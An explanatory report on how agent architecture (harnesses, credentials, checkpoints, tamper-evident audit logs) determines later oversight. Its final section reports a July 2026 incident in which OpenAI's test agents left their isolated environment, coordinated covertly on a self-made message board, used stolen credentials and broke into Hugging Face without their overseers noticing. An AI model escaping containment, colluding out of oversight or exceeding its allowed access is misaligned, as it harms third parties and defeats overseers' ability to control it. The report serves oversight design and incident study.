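# How the Design of AI Agent Systems Decides Whether They Can Be Overseen Later

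## The parts of an agent system and where oversight attaches

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on the world, for example to send emails, query databases, edit files or move money. The agent is built around a model, which consists of weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The harness is the software that feeds the model context, carries out its tool calls and keeps its state from one step to the next. It usually holds credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that give their holder access to a system), and it may record what happened. The developer builds the model or the agent and the deployer puts it to use, though sometimes one company does both.

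Companies released agents at a sharply faster rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026). Its companion report on agents warns that basic architectural decisions become locked in at the design stage, and that there can be far less opportunity to add meaningful controls after deployment.

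Those decisions concern much more than the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, criticizes the Act for treating AI as a set of separate objects and argues that oversight should cover the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does. A single request shows where these parts sit.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an employee of an online shop types "refund this customer" into a support agent. The harness adds the customer's messages, the order history and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function, in this case one that refunds 40 dollars on order 4417. The harness has not yet run the function, so no money has moved.

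Whoever runs the model can read its inputs and outputs and can refuse to answer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a by-product of running the system. Two design choices take this access away from an outside provider. The business using the agent can run the weights on its own machines, so the model's developer sees nothing, or the provider can promise not to keep the text. Chan and colleagues found that cloud companies already offered such terms to some customers, though automatic abuse checks still ran and Google kept logs for 72 hours under what it called "no logging".

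The tool call then reaches the harness, which can run it at once or pass it through a checkpoint that allows, blocks, holds or records each call before it runs, a step called mediation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint called Aegis, which checks the contents of each call against the deployer's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The timing result is more reliable than the attack result, because 48 attacks provide little evidence of how well Aegis would stop an adversary who studied it first.

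A checkpoint can check only the calls that pass through it, in the form they arrive. If the developer gives the agent a general command line and leaves the payment key where any command can read it, the agent can issue a refund without using the refund tool. The checkpoint then receives a command instead of a refund call, and has to detect that the command moves money.

To carry out an approved call, the harness attaches a credential and contacts the payment company. If the credential is the employee's own login, the request appears to come from the employee. A better credential would belong to the agent, name the employee it acts for, cap refunds at 100 dollars and expire that night. The payment company could then reject a 4,000-dollar refund even if the harness failed to block it. It could also trace the delegation chain, which runs from the person who gave authority, through agents and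 tools, to the action. Most of these benefits are lost if all the shop's software shares one permanent administrator key. Nobody can then tell which program used the key, or revoke it without breaking every other program that depends on it.

The payment company sees only the requests that reach it, not the conversation behind them, but it can log, delay or refuse those requests. An agent identifier shows that a request comes from an agent, and which agent or whose. With one, the company could apply different rules to agents. A developer can get around this by having the agent click through the company's ordinary website as a person would, a workaround that Chan and colleagues foresaw.

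Last, the harness may record what the agent did. An ordinary log might hold "refund issued, 14:02". An audit record is a structured record of actions and authority, made so that an outsider can check it later. For the same refund, it would include the amount, the order, the person who gave the instruction and any approval. How strong the record is as evidence depends heavily on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals, and then the entry "manager approved" proves only that the agent wrote those words. The payment company's entry is stronger evidence because the shop cannot alter it.

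### Reconstructing, restricting and stopping

A manager, auditor or regulator may want to reconstruct what an agent did last month, restrict what it can do next month, or stop it today. A system's design can allow any one of these without allowing the others.

A harness that logs every tool call but runs each one immediately will record a thousand mistaken refunds without preventing any of them. The opposite arrangement, which blocks actions but keeps no record, is also common. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that filters out abusive messages as they appear but keeps no chat history. A shop with such a filter would block any refund over the limit but could not discover, a month later, that hundreds of small ones went to the same account. Similarly, a model provider under a no-logging contract can close the shop's account within minutes but may be unable to tell an investigator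 anything about what the agent did.

An operator can stop an agent by halting one run, and a provider can recall a whole version from everyone who uses it, but neither recovers money the agent has already spent. The Singapore report recommends that shutdown mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot interfere with them, and it assigns responsibility for reversing the agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs. An agent can also start other agents to do parts of its task, and these may keep running after an operator halts the first one. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had started sub-agents.

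Who holds these powers depends largely on where the harness and the weights are. Hosted weights stay on a provider's servers, and users reach them over a network. The user or deployer holds and runs local weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted harness runs on the servers of a company that offers the agent as a service, and a local harness runs on the user's machine.

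| | Hosted weights | Local weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted harness** | *A company offers an agent online, using its own or a supplier's hosted model.* Log: the company, at every step; a separate model supplier, only the text to and from the model. Restrict: the company at each tool call, the supplier at the model. Withdraw: either of them, for all users at once. | *A deployer downloads an open-weight model and offers an agent online.* Log: the deployer, at every step; the model's developer, nothing. Restrict: the deployer. Withdraw: the deployer can close the service; the developer cannot recall the weights. |
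| **Local harness** | *An agent on a laptop calls a model over the network.* Log: the user, at every step; the provider, only the text to and from the model. Restrict: the user at each tool call, the provider by refusing requests. Withdraw: the provider can cut off the model, but the user can connect the harness to another. | *Everything runs on the user's machine.* Log: the user, if the user chooses to. Restrict: the user. Withdraw: the user alone. |

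The table shows who has the ability, whether or not they use it. The lower-left cell is the easiest to misjudge, because the provider sees the tool call the model proposed and whatever result the harness sends back, but can't independently see what ran on the laptop. In the lower-right cell, outsiders can oversee only the agent's use of their services. A bank can refuse the agent's requests, and a company that rents out computing power can notice an unusually large deployment.

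### Code as a regulator

The idea that technical choices of this kind act as rules predates AI agents. In *Code v2*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) argues that software and hardware regulate what people do online, alongside law. He uses "regulability" to mean a government's capacity to regulate behaviour within its proper reach, which is a matter of degree. To regulate well, a government needs to know who someone is, where they are and what they are doing, and the internet's original design offered no simple way to learn any of this.

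Lessig argues that regulability is "a function of design," and his best illustration is a pair of university networks from the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously, because the provost, a free-speech scholar, wanted it that way. Harvard Law School admitted only registered machines and could trace what each one did. Both connected to the same internet, but Harvard could hold a user to account far more easily. An agent system's regulability is how far its design lets an outside authority see and change what happens in it. Agent identifiers help show who acted, and audit records help show what they did.

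More regulability is not better in itself; Chicago's network protected something worth having. A design can also change. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig observes that people can add identification on top of the internet's basic protocols, with more or less privacy, and he expected commerce to do much of the building. One kind of certificate proves only that its holder is an adult, while another also reveals the holder's name, address and profession. The same choice arises for agents. An identifier could confirm that a particular shop stands behind a refund without naming the employee.

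Oversight also depends on who owns each part. In *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig (1999) writes that the French government wanted Netscape to change its browser's encryption so that the government could read the traffic. Netscape reportedly said it could do little, because it had opened the browser's source code and anyone who disliked the French version could swap in another. The columns of the table differ in roughly the same way. A rule that a provider enforces on hosted weights binds every user, whereas a safeguard inside an open-weight model lasts until somebody removes it, which the Singapore report describes as relatively easy. The analogy is imperfect, since Lessig also argued that programmers can read open code and spot the unwanted piece, and nobody can yet read weights like that. But it still holds on the point that matters here, because users can replace or retrain the weights.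 Lessig also allowed that a world of open code could become quite regulable if most people carried digital certificates. A bank that demands a signed identifier from every agent relies on the same kind of credential.

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepts that code regulates but thinks Lessig was wrong to class it with physical architecture. Software applies its rules automatically, prevents acts that law would punish afterwards, and can enforce almost any rule that programmers can state precisely. It is well suited to enforcing a 100-dollar cap, but not a policy like "Be generous when we have treated the customer badly." A deployer who wants that policy followed will need a person to review and judge what the agent did.

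### What can wait and what cannot

The usual argument for settling these questions early comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, whose 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design would have been simple to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI agents when discussing attempts to make access to them more equal.

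Rather than rely on better forecasting, Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo, and keeping other options open. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies become hard to change because others develop around them, so that changing one means changing many. Croy also reasonably objects that correctability costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much of it is worth buying.

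The objection applies to agents, but less strongly than it did to the car. Some of the overhead is known, including the 8.3 milliseconds. A refund agent's failures are also partly predictable, because shops have long dealt with careless staff and faulty payment software. Croy similarly concedes that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

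Some features can be added later. If every tool call already passes through one harness, a developer can add a checkpoint with modest effort and lower a refund cap by changing a setting. A new log field is also easy to add, but it only records data from that day on. Nian and colleagues stress that an investigator cannot recover a field that the system never captured, or make an old record more trustworthy than it was. They tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text when the logs are gone. With every agent identifier removed, it was 21 to 25 per cent accurate, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the alternatives. The method has to be in place beforehand, because it plants a hidden statistical signal in the text as the agents generate it.

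Separate identity for an agent is hard to add late because, as Collingridge argued, a technology becomes harder to change once other things depend on it. If a company has connected thirty services through one shared key, giving the agent its own credential means reworking all thirty connections, and some services may have no way to accept it. Releasing a model's weights is the extreme case, since the developer can't recall the copies.

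### The 2024 visibility proposal

Much of the current debate starts from a paper by Chan and colleagues on visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three kinds of measures for increasing it.

Agent identifiers could mark some or all outputs, be visible to few or many parties, and point to a particular agent or show only that an agent was involved. A deployer could attach an "agent card" listing the underlying system, its permissions and the people responsible. A regulator who heard of an agent running financial scams could then match the identifier on a transaction to the card, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Real-time monitoring would flag bad behaviour as it happens. It suits clear rules, such as spending limits, and can also detect patterns across many agents, such as prices that move suspiciously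 together. Activity logs are for harms that nobody recognises at the time. An agent that screens job applicants might be biased for years before anyone notices, so its logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired.

The paper offers these measures as options to scale with risk and does not call for immediate adoption. Nian and colleagues remark that it outlines mechanisms without implementing a full audit system. Their own paper breaks auditability into five conditions. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and judge its actions. A more serious limit is that the proposal relies on deployers, who already see an agent's inputs and outputs. For cases where people run agents themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest that computing providers or the services that agents use could require proof that a user has adopted the measures.

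Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents take over much of what people do, information about agents will be very nearly information about their users. It is also easier to collect, because it passes through a few companies. Monitoring the customers of the handful of firms that dominate cloud computing would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks and websites served only agents from certified deployers, users could be tied to companies that log too much or whose agents work badly in their language. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less where the stakes are low, restricting who may see identifiable records, and starting with voluntary standards, perhaps with a free certificate service so that people who run their own agents can still identify them. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary for general readers, adds that information is useful only if someone has a process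 for acting on it.

The paper does not settle how much a log should contain. A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator, but it costs more to keep and is more dangerous to the people it describes.

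## What a log must record for an audit to reach a verdict

One way to decide how much an agent's log should contain is to start from the questions someone will later have to answer from it, as Nian and colleagues do in *Auditable Agents*. In their example, a company agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the message gave away private information. An auditor then has to establish what happened, whether it broke the company's rules, and who was responsible.

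They write the auditor's verdict in five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here, s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is the finding, either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule. The fourth part, r, is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from later changes. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five conditions.

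### The five conditions

*Action recoverability* means that the log holds enough to reconstruct every action a rule might cover. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity separately, because a log can miss whole events or leave out details of the events it records. Suppose an agent queries the customer database ten times, and an auditor needs the time, query text, data returned and caller for each query. If the log lists all ten queries but records only their times, coverage is 100 per cent and fidelity is 25 per cent. The auditor can't tell from this log whose data the agent read.

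*Lifecycle coverage* means recording the steps around an action, such as blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs to other agents. In the email case, the agent might first have tried to send a different message, been blocked by a policy check, reworded the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, the auditor can't tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get around the check. When a log shows no retry, the auditor also can't tell whether none took place or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave that problem open and suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

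*Policy checkability* means that someone can apply a rule mechanically to the log. This restricts the framework to rules like "this tool requires prior approval". Nian and colleagues do not claim to handle rules that call for judgement about content, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

*Responsibility attribution* requires a record of the whole delegation chain. If one agent hands a task to a second, which runs a third-party add-on that calls an outside service, an auditor with a log of only the final call can identify just the last agent in the chain. *Evidence integrity* means that no one could have altered the record unnoticed, and the other four conditions depend on it.

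Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable when it passes a threshold on each of five conditions, but they give no guidance on setting the thresholds. Their case for exactly five conditions is partly circular because it rests on a form of verdict they chose, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the five are complete. The integrity condition looks too strict if it applies to the agent's own log alone, because an auditor can often rely on an editable log when someone else's mail server holds matching entries.

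### A rule that nobody can check

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any email containing customer data before its agent sends it to outsiders. On Tuesday at 14:02 the agent sends such an email. The log for that week holds 6,000 events, each with a time, a tool, the arguments and the result. It has no field for approvals, and the screen on which managers approve messages writes nothing to the log.

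The auditor finds the email, its recipient and its attachment within minutes. A manager may have clicked "approve" at 14:01, or the agent may never have asked anyone, but the log would contain the same 6,000 entries either way. The only correct finding is that compliance is undecidable from this record. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the manager may have given an approval that the log didn't record.

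Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires. If some field in F is absent from every logged step that could bear on the rule, then the rule is undecidable from that log, because deciding it requires all of F. The proof does not depend on the number of events, so a log of six million entries that lacked the field would be no better than a log of 6,000 that lacked it.

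They concede that the result is not deep. It is also a little too broad as stated, because an email to a colleague complies with this company's rule whether or not anyone approved it, and the recipient's address is enough to show that. The proposition is safest when F contains only the fields that determine the verdict in the particular case. For the disputed email, the verdict depends on approval, which the developer decided months earlier not to record.

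An approval record needs more than a yes-or-no field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, works through an invented case, similar to a law firm's, in which an agent emails documents to outsiders. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorization server issues after a signed-in person approves it. The grant records the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment. An auditor can then check that the person approved this file for this recipient before the agent sent it, though even a perfect grant can't show what the person understood. One email has only a confirmation from the agent's chat window. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no matching grant, so the auditor can report a violation. For another email, the server lost the relevant hour of its log in a storage migration, so the finding is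 again undecidable.

An auditor can refute the claim that a person approved every external email by proving a single exception. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every external email sent, including any that the agent's log omits.

For the disputed email, the five conditions require a fairly short list of fields. The last column matters because a record is worth more when somebody other than the agent writes it.

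| Auditor's question | What the record needs | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Recipient, attachment fingerprint, time, delivery result | The mail server, matched against the harness's log |
| In what context? | Earlier drafts, blocked attempts, retries, handoffs | The harness |
| Did it comply? | Version of the rule, category of data, and an approval naming the recipient and attachment | A separate approval service |
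| Who was responsible? | The chain from employee to agent to add-on to tool | Each party that passes authority on |
| Can anyone trust it? | Links between entries, signatures, a copy of the latest link | An outside party, for the copy |

### Making alterations visible

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that a later check reveals any alteration, but nobody can make it impossible to alter. Nian and colleagues grade tamper evidence from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table.

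Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. Nothing mathematically links one entry to the next, so the auditor has to trust the storage system and whoever administers it.

At level 2 the system chains the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fixed-length code. The usual function is SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code. Each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

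h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, but a toy rule shows the mechanism. To get each new code, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the refund amount, and keep the last three digits. The starting code is 100.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Code |
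|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 7 × 100 + 40 = 740 | 740 |
| 2 | $250 | 7 × 740 + 250 = 5,430 | 430 |
| 3 | $60 | 7 × 430 + 60 = 3,070 | 070 |

Now somebody changes the second refund from 250 dollars to 25. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 205 for that entry, where the log has 430. The culprit could overwrite 430 with 205, but then the third code should be 495 and the log has 070. Hiding one change means recalculating every code after it. (The toy rule is useless for real security, since a refund of 1,250 dollars would also produce 430.)

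*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorization service that runs on a different machine from the agent, also numbers its log entries. Its checking tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, identifying it as a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry. This gives an investigator a starting point.

Level 3 adds digital signatures. The system signs entries, or batches of them, with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed exactly that text. An outside auditor can therefore check the log without relying on the system that produced it. But if a company keeps an editable log for a year and signs it when a regulator asks to see it, the signature proves only that the log has not changed since it was signed.

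### What an intact chain leaves out

In the toy example, somebody who controls the whole log can change the second refund to 25 dollars and then write 205 and 495 in place of the old codes. The new chain is internally consistent, and if the same person holds the signing key, the new signatures are valid too. To catch this, an outsider must have recorded the old final code, 070, before the change. *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the latest code to outside storage for this reason, and warns that a complete rewrite is otherwise undetectable. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes placing such codes on a blockchain, points out that auditors must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems.

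Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone removes the third refund, the log ends at 430 and every remaining link is still correct. The newest entries can also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) demonstrated this on Oathpost, a checkpoint that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost normally waits until its database has saved the decision to disk before it answers the agent. Shaw switched the database to a faster setting that confirms a save slightly early, then crashed it in five test runs. The log lost seven decisions that the agent's side had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

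Shaw tested Oathpost at its normal setting in 70 runs across 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, frozen processes, network cuts and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, the log included every decision that reached the agent's side. This is good evidence that a careful design can keep complete records through ordinary breakdowns, though it comes from one product on one laptop, and Shaw assumed an honest operator. A dishonest administrator could have removed the newest entries, because several hundred at a time had no signed checkpoint covering them.

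The same tests show why an auditor should not assume that a call logged as "allowed" was carried out. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's side and 4,548 more that arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting. Under strict settings those calls never ran, so an auditor who counted log entries would have overstated what the agent did.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. In the email case from *Auditable Claims*, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. *Auditable Claims* proves, under a simple model, that records written only by the audited party can never establish that every action complied, because the records would look the same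 if the party had taken one more action and left it out. The practical remedy is a second, independent record. *Auditable Claims* cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a harness's hash chain over its own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

### The cost of recording first

The main evidence that agents can meet these requirements without slowing down much is Aegis, the checkpoint that signs and chains its records as it runs. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99 per cent of 1,000 test calls were delayed by about 23 milliseconds or less. The 48 attacks it blocked are little evidence about auditing, since a system can block an attack and still keep a poor record of it. False alarms matter more in daily use. At the 1.2 per cent rate reported earlier, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would trigger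 about 120 false alarms, and each would block legitimate work or make it wait for a person.

The 8.3 milliseconds may also leave out the time spent waiting for the record to reach the disk, which Nian and colleagues don't list among the steps the figure includes. In Shaw's tests, saving the entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision. Entries in a chain have to be written one after another, so a single customer organisation could sustain a median of only 58.5 decisions per second. That is plenty for a refund agent but might not be enough for a large company whose agents all write to one chain, though Shaw found that four organisations with separate chains together handled about three times as many decisions as one.

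A harder choice is what the agent should do when the log is unavailable. Stopping turns a database fault into an outage for customers, but carrying on leaves no ordinary record of the actions taken during the fault, which is when an investigator most wants one. Oathpost's software can either refuse the call or let it run and save a local note that the call ran without a decision. Shaw points out that the second behaviour is the default, so a deployer who wants "no record, no action" has to choose it explicitly.

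Investigators could reconstruct only a small part of a missing log afterwards. The hidden-signal method that Nian and colleagues describe correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of a joint text in their main tests, which used four to six agents. After they stripped every agent identifier, accuracy dropped to the 21 to 25 per cent reported earlier. Blind guessing among four to six names would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, so the result looks weak, but competing methods did far worse, which suggests that the scoring was stricter than this comparison assumes. The method can recover who wrote a passage but not whether a manager approved sending it, and Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for logging.

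### Debugging logs and audit records

Most agent developers already keep logs, mainly to find out why their software failed. For the disputed email, a debugging log might contain "send_email ok, 212 ms". That is enough for a developer investigating slow emails, but an auditor needs nearly all the fields in the table above.

An audit log must also be kept more reliably than a debugging log. Developers reasonably let a debugging log drop entries when the system is busy, change its format between versions, and delete old files to save space. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking software actions against rules, keeps its decision log in memory and discards the oldest entries when that fills up. Shaw also mentions a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in live use. Such losses are tolerable in debugging, but they may remove the one entry an auditor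 needs.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) objects to treating audit as ordinary logging with a compliance label, and argues that evidence should be designed from the start for auditors, regulators and incident responders. Nian and colleagues similarly criticize the dashboards developers use to monitor agents, which may display every prompt and tool name but omit who approved a call, what category of data it touched and on whose behalf the agent made it.

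### What agent projects record in practice

The best available figures on current practice come from *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), a study of 70 publicly available agent projects, including OpenHands, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Wei fixed the list of projects on 23 March 2026. AI agents searched the code under a written protocol, and human researchers checked the passages the agents found and made the final judgements.

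| Audit capability | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No explicit trail of security events | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records with actors, actions and times | 20% |
| Tamper-evident records | 5% |

About three quarters of the projects had either no audit record or only a plain-text one. By contrast, 83 per cent isolated the agent's actions from the rest of the machine to at least some extent. Developers seem to have put more work into limiting the damage an agent can do than into being able to explain that damage afterwards.

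These percentages are rough. Five per cent of 70 projects is 3.5 and 35 per cent is 24.5, so Wei must have rounded or estimated, and the study gives no counts for this table. Researchers re-examined 15 projects and agreed with the first coding on 94 per cent of fields, but Wei did not correct that figure for chance agreement, which can be high when most projects fall into a few categories. For large projects, the team read only samples of the code and could have missed a logging component. Outsiders can't check individual judgements because the coded data remain internal.

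At least one other number in the study is impossible as defined. Wei reports that isolation and structured safety controls occur together in 89 per cent of projects, but only 83 per cent have any isolation. The audit figures may still be right, but this is a reason to treat them as approximate.

The figures also depend on the sample. Sixteen of the 70 projects are variants or relatives of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Projects could qualify with about 500 lines of code, and a hobby project counts as much as Codex. Companies may add their own logging when they deploy one of these harnesses, and closed commercial products could be better or worse. The study supports only the modest conclusion that, in early 2026, a developer who picked up a public agent project could not assume it came with an audit record.

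A second measurement from Nian and colleagues is less direct. Their scanning tool reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source projects and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Nian and colleagues use these weaknesses as a proxy for untrustworthy records, arguing that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy ones. That is plausible, but a project could have many such flaws and excellent logs, or the reverse. The raw count may also be inflated. When they ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and automatic triage dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers.

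*Auditable Agents* makes a strong case that missing log fields keep audits from reaching a verdict, but its evidence for how often this happens is weaker. All of its measurements come from tools built by its own authors, who have not yet taken a deployed agent through a complete audit, from log to verdict.

### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists auditability as one of its ten principles for managing agents, and its companion report divides the work between agent developers and deployers. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering, and use them for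 alerts and incident response.

A deployer can lengthen retention or restrict who reads the log, but usually can't switch on an approval field that the developer's harness never captures. The developer can't know that one shop needs approval above 100 dollars and another above 1,000. A checkpoint for tool calls is a natural place to combine their contributions, because the developer builds it and the deployer supplies its rules.

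The protection of the logs is the weak point, because it is the deployer's responsibility and an audit may well be about the deployer's conduct. The companion report's division of auditability work doesn't assign an outside party to hold a copy of the latest hash, though the arguments in *Auditable Claims* suggest that one should. The law doesn't yet solve this problem either, since the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim.

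Detailed logs also create a store of sensitive data, and some business customers want their suppliers to keep none. Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log, however, breaks the chain that links its entries. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining a hash of each message instead of the message itself. After the retention period, the system erases the message but keeps the hash, so auditors can still verify the chain and the decision stays on record. They can then prove that the agent sent something at 14:02 under a certain approval, but can no longer read it. Somebody could still recover short or predictable content, such as a refund amount, by testing guesses against the hash, unless the system mixes a secret random value into the hash.

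When several agents work together, the companion report makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That works inside one company. But if a shop's agent deals with a delivery firm's agent, each company holds only part of the record and may not want to show it to the other. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how the two companies could support a joint verdict without either handing over its whole record.

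## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents in the test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. For several days, neither company knew that the other held part of the record of the event. Hugging Face had a log of the intruder's actions but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI, which had transcripts of its agents at work, did not know that they had attacked anyone.

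### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people at each company knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's responders traced it to a cyberattack test and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
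| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and shut them out. OpenAI did not notice. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. |
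| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI's responders to begin stopping the tests, about five and a half hours later. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |

Agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another on the message board. People at OpenAI had noticed the board twice by the end of June, but according to OpenAI, its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. The logs were adequate at this stage, and the failure was mostly in communication inside the company. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

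On July 16, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not say who was behind it. It had more than 17,000 recorded events and had worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it could not tell whether the agent ran on a hosted model that someone had tricked or on an unrestricted open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI admitted its role five days later, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

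The two companies identified the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The server address happened to serve as an agent identifier, but the kind that Chan and colleagues proposed would probably have done little here, because agents that evade their developer's controls can't be relied on to present one.

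### One credential for many agents

OpenAI's research agents installed software packages through a shared internal service, and many of them logged in with the same credential. OpenAI describes this sharing as deliberate. Like the shop's single administrator key, the credential did not show which agent had written a file. This mattered because the agents sharing it had begun to cooperate without permission, and it was important to know which of them had started it.

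OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, before the July intrusion, so the credential does not explain why OpenAI missed the break-in. Removing a shared credential improves attribution only if something more specific replaces it, and this change did not give each agent its own identity. On the rebuilt service, agents soon set up a new message board using requests that required no credential, which left the service with even less information for identifying who sent them.

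METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence of how hard attribution became. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents signed their messages with names they had made up for themselves. To find out which run had written a message, the investigators had to search the agents' transcripts for the action that posted it. They at first mistook one agent's name for the title of a project phase, and discovered the mistake only on their third visit to OpenAI.

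Self-chosen names are weak evidence because one agent could sign as another. Hugging Face faced a similar difficulty because the agents had used its ordinary users' credentials. Log entries made with a stolen credential identify its owner, who had no part in the attack.

### Safeguards in products and in research

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a problem before it acts or answers. OpenAI used AI monitors to read this text and flag suspicious plans. By July the monitors covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run them on these evaluations.

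OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, which was sensible because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only reads and raises alerts would have barely changed the test scores. It would have needed computing power and some staff time to deal with false alarms.

According to OpenAI, the monitors it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitors, because OpenAI made them better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. A person received the June 27 alert and had enough information to link it to the message board, but the run continued.

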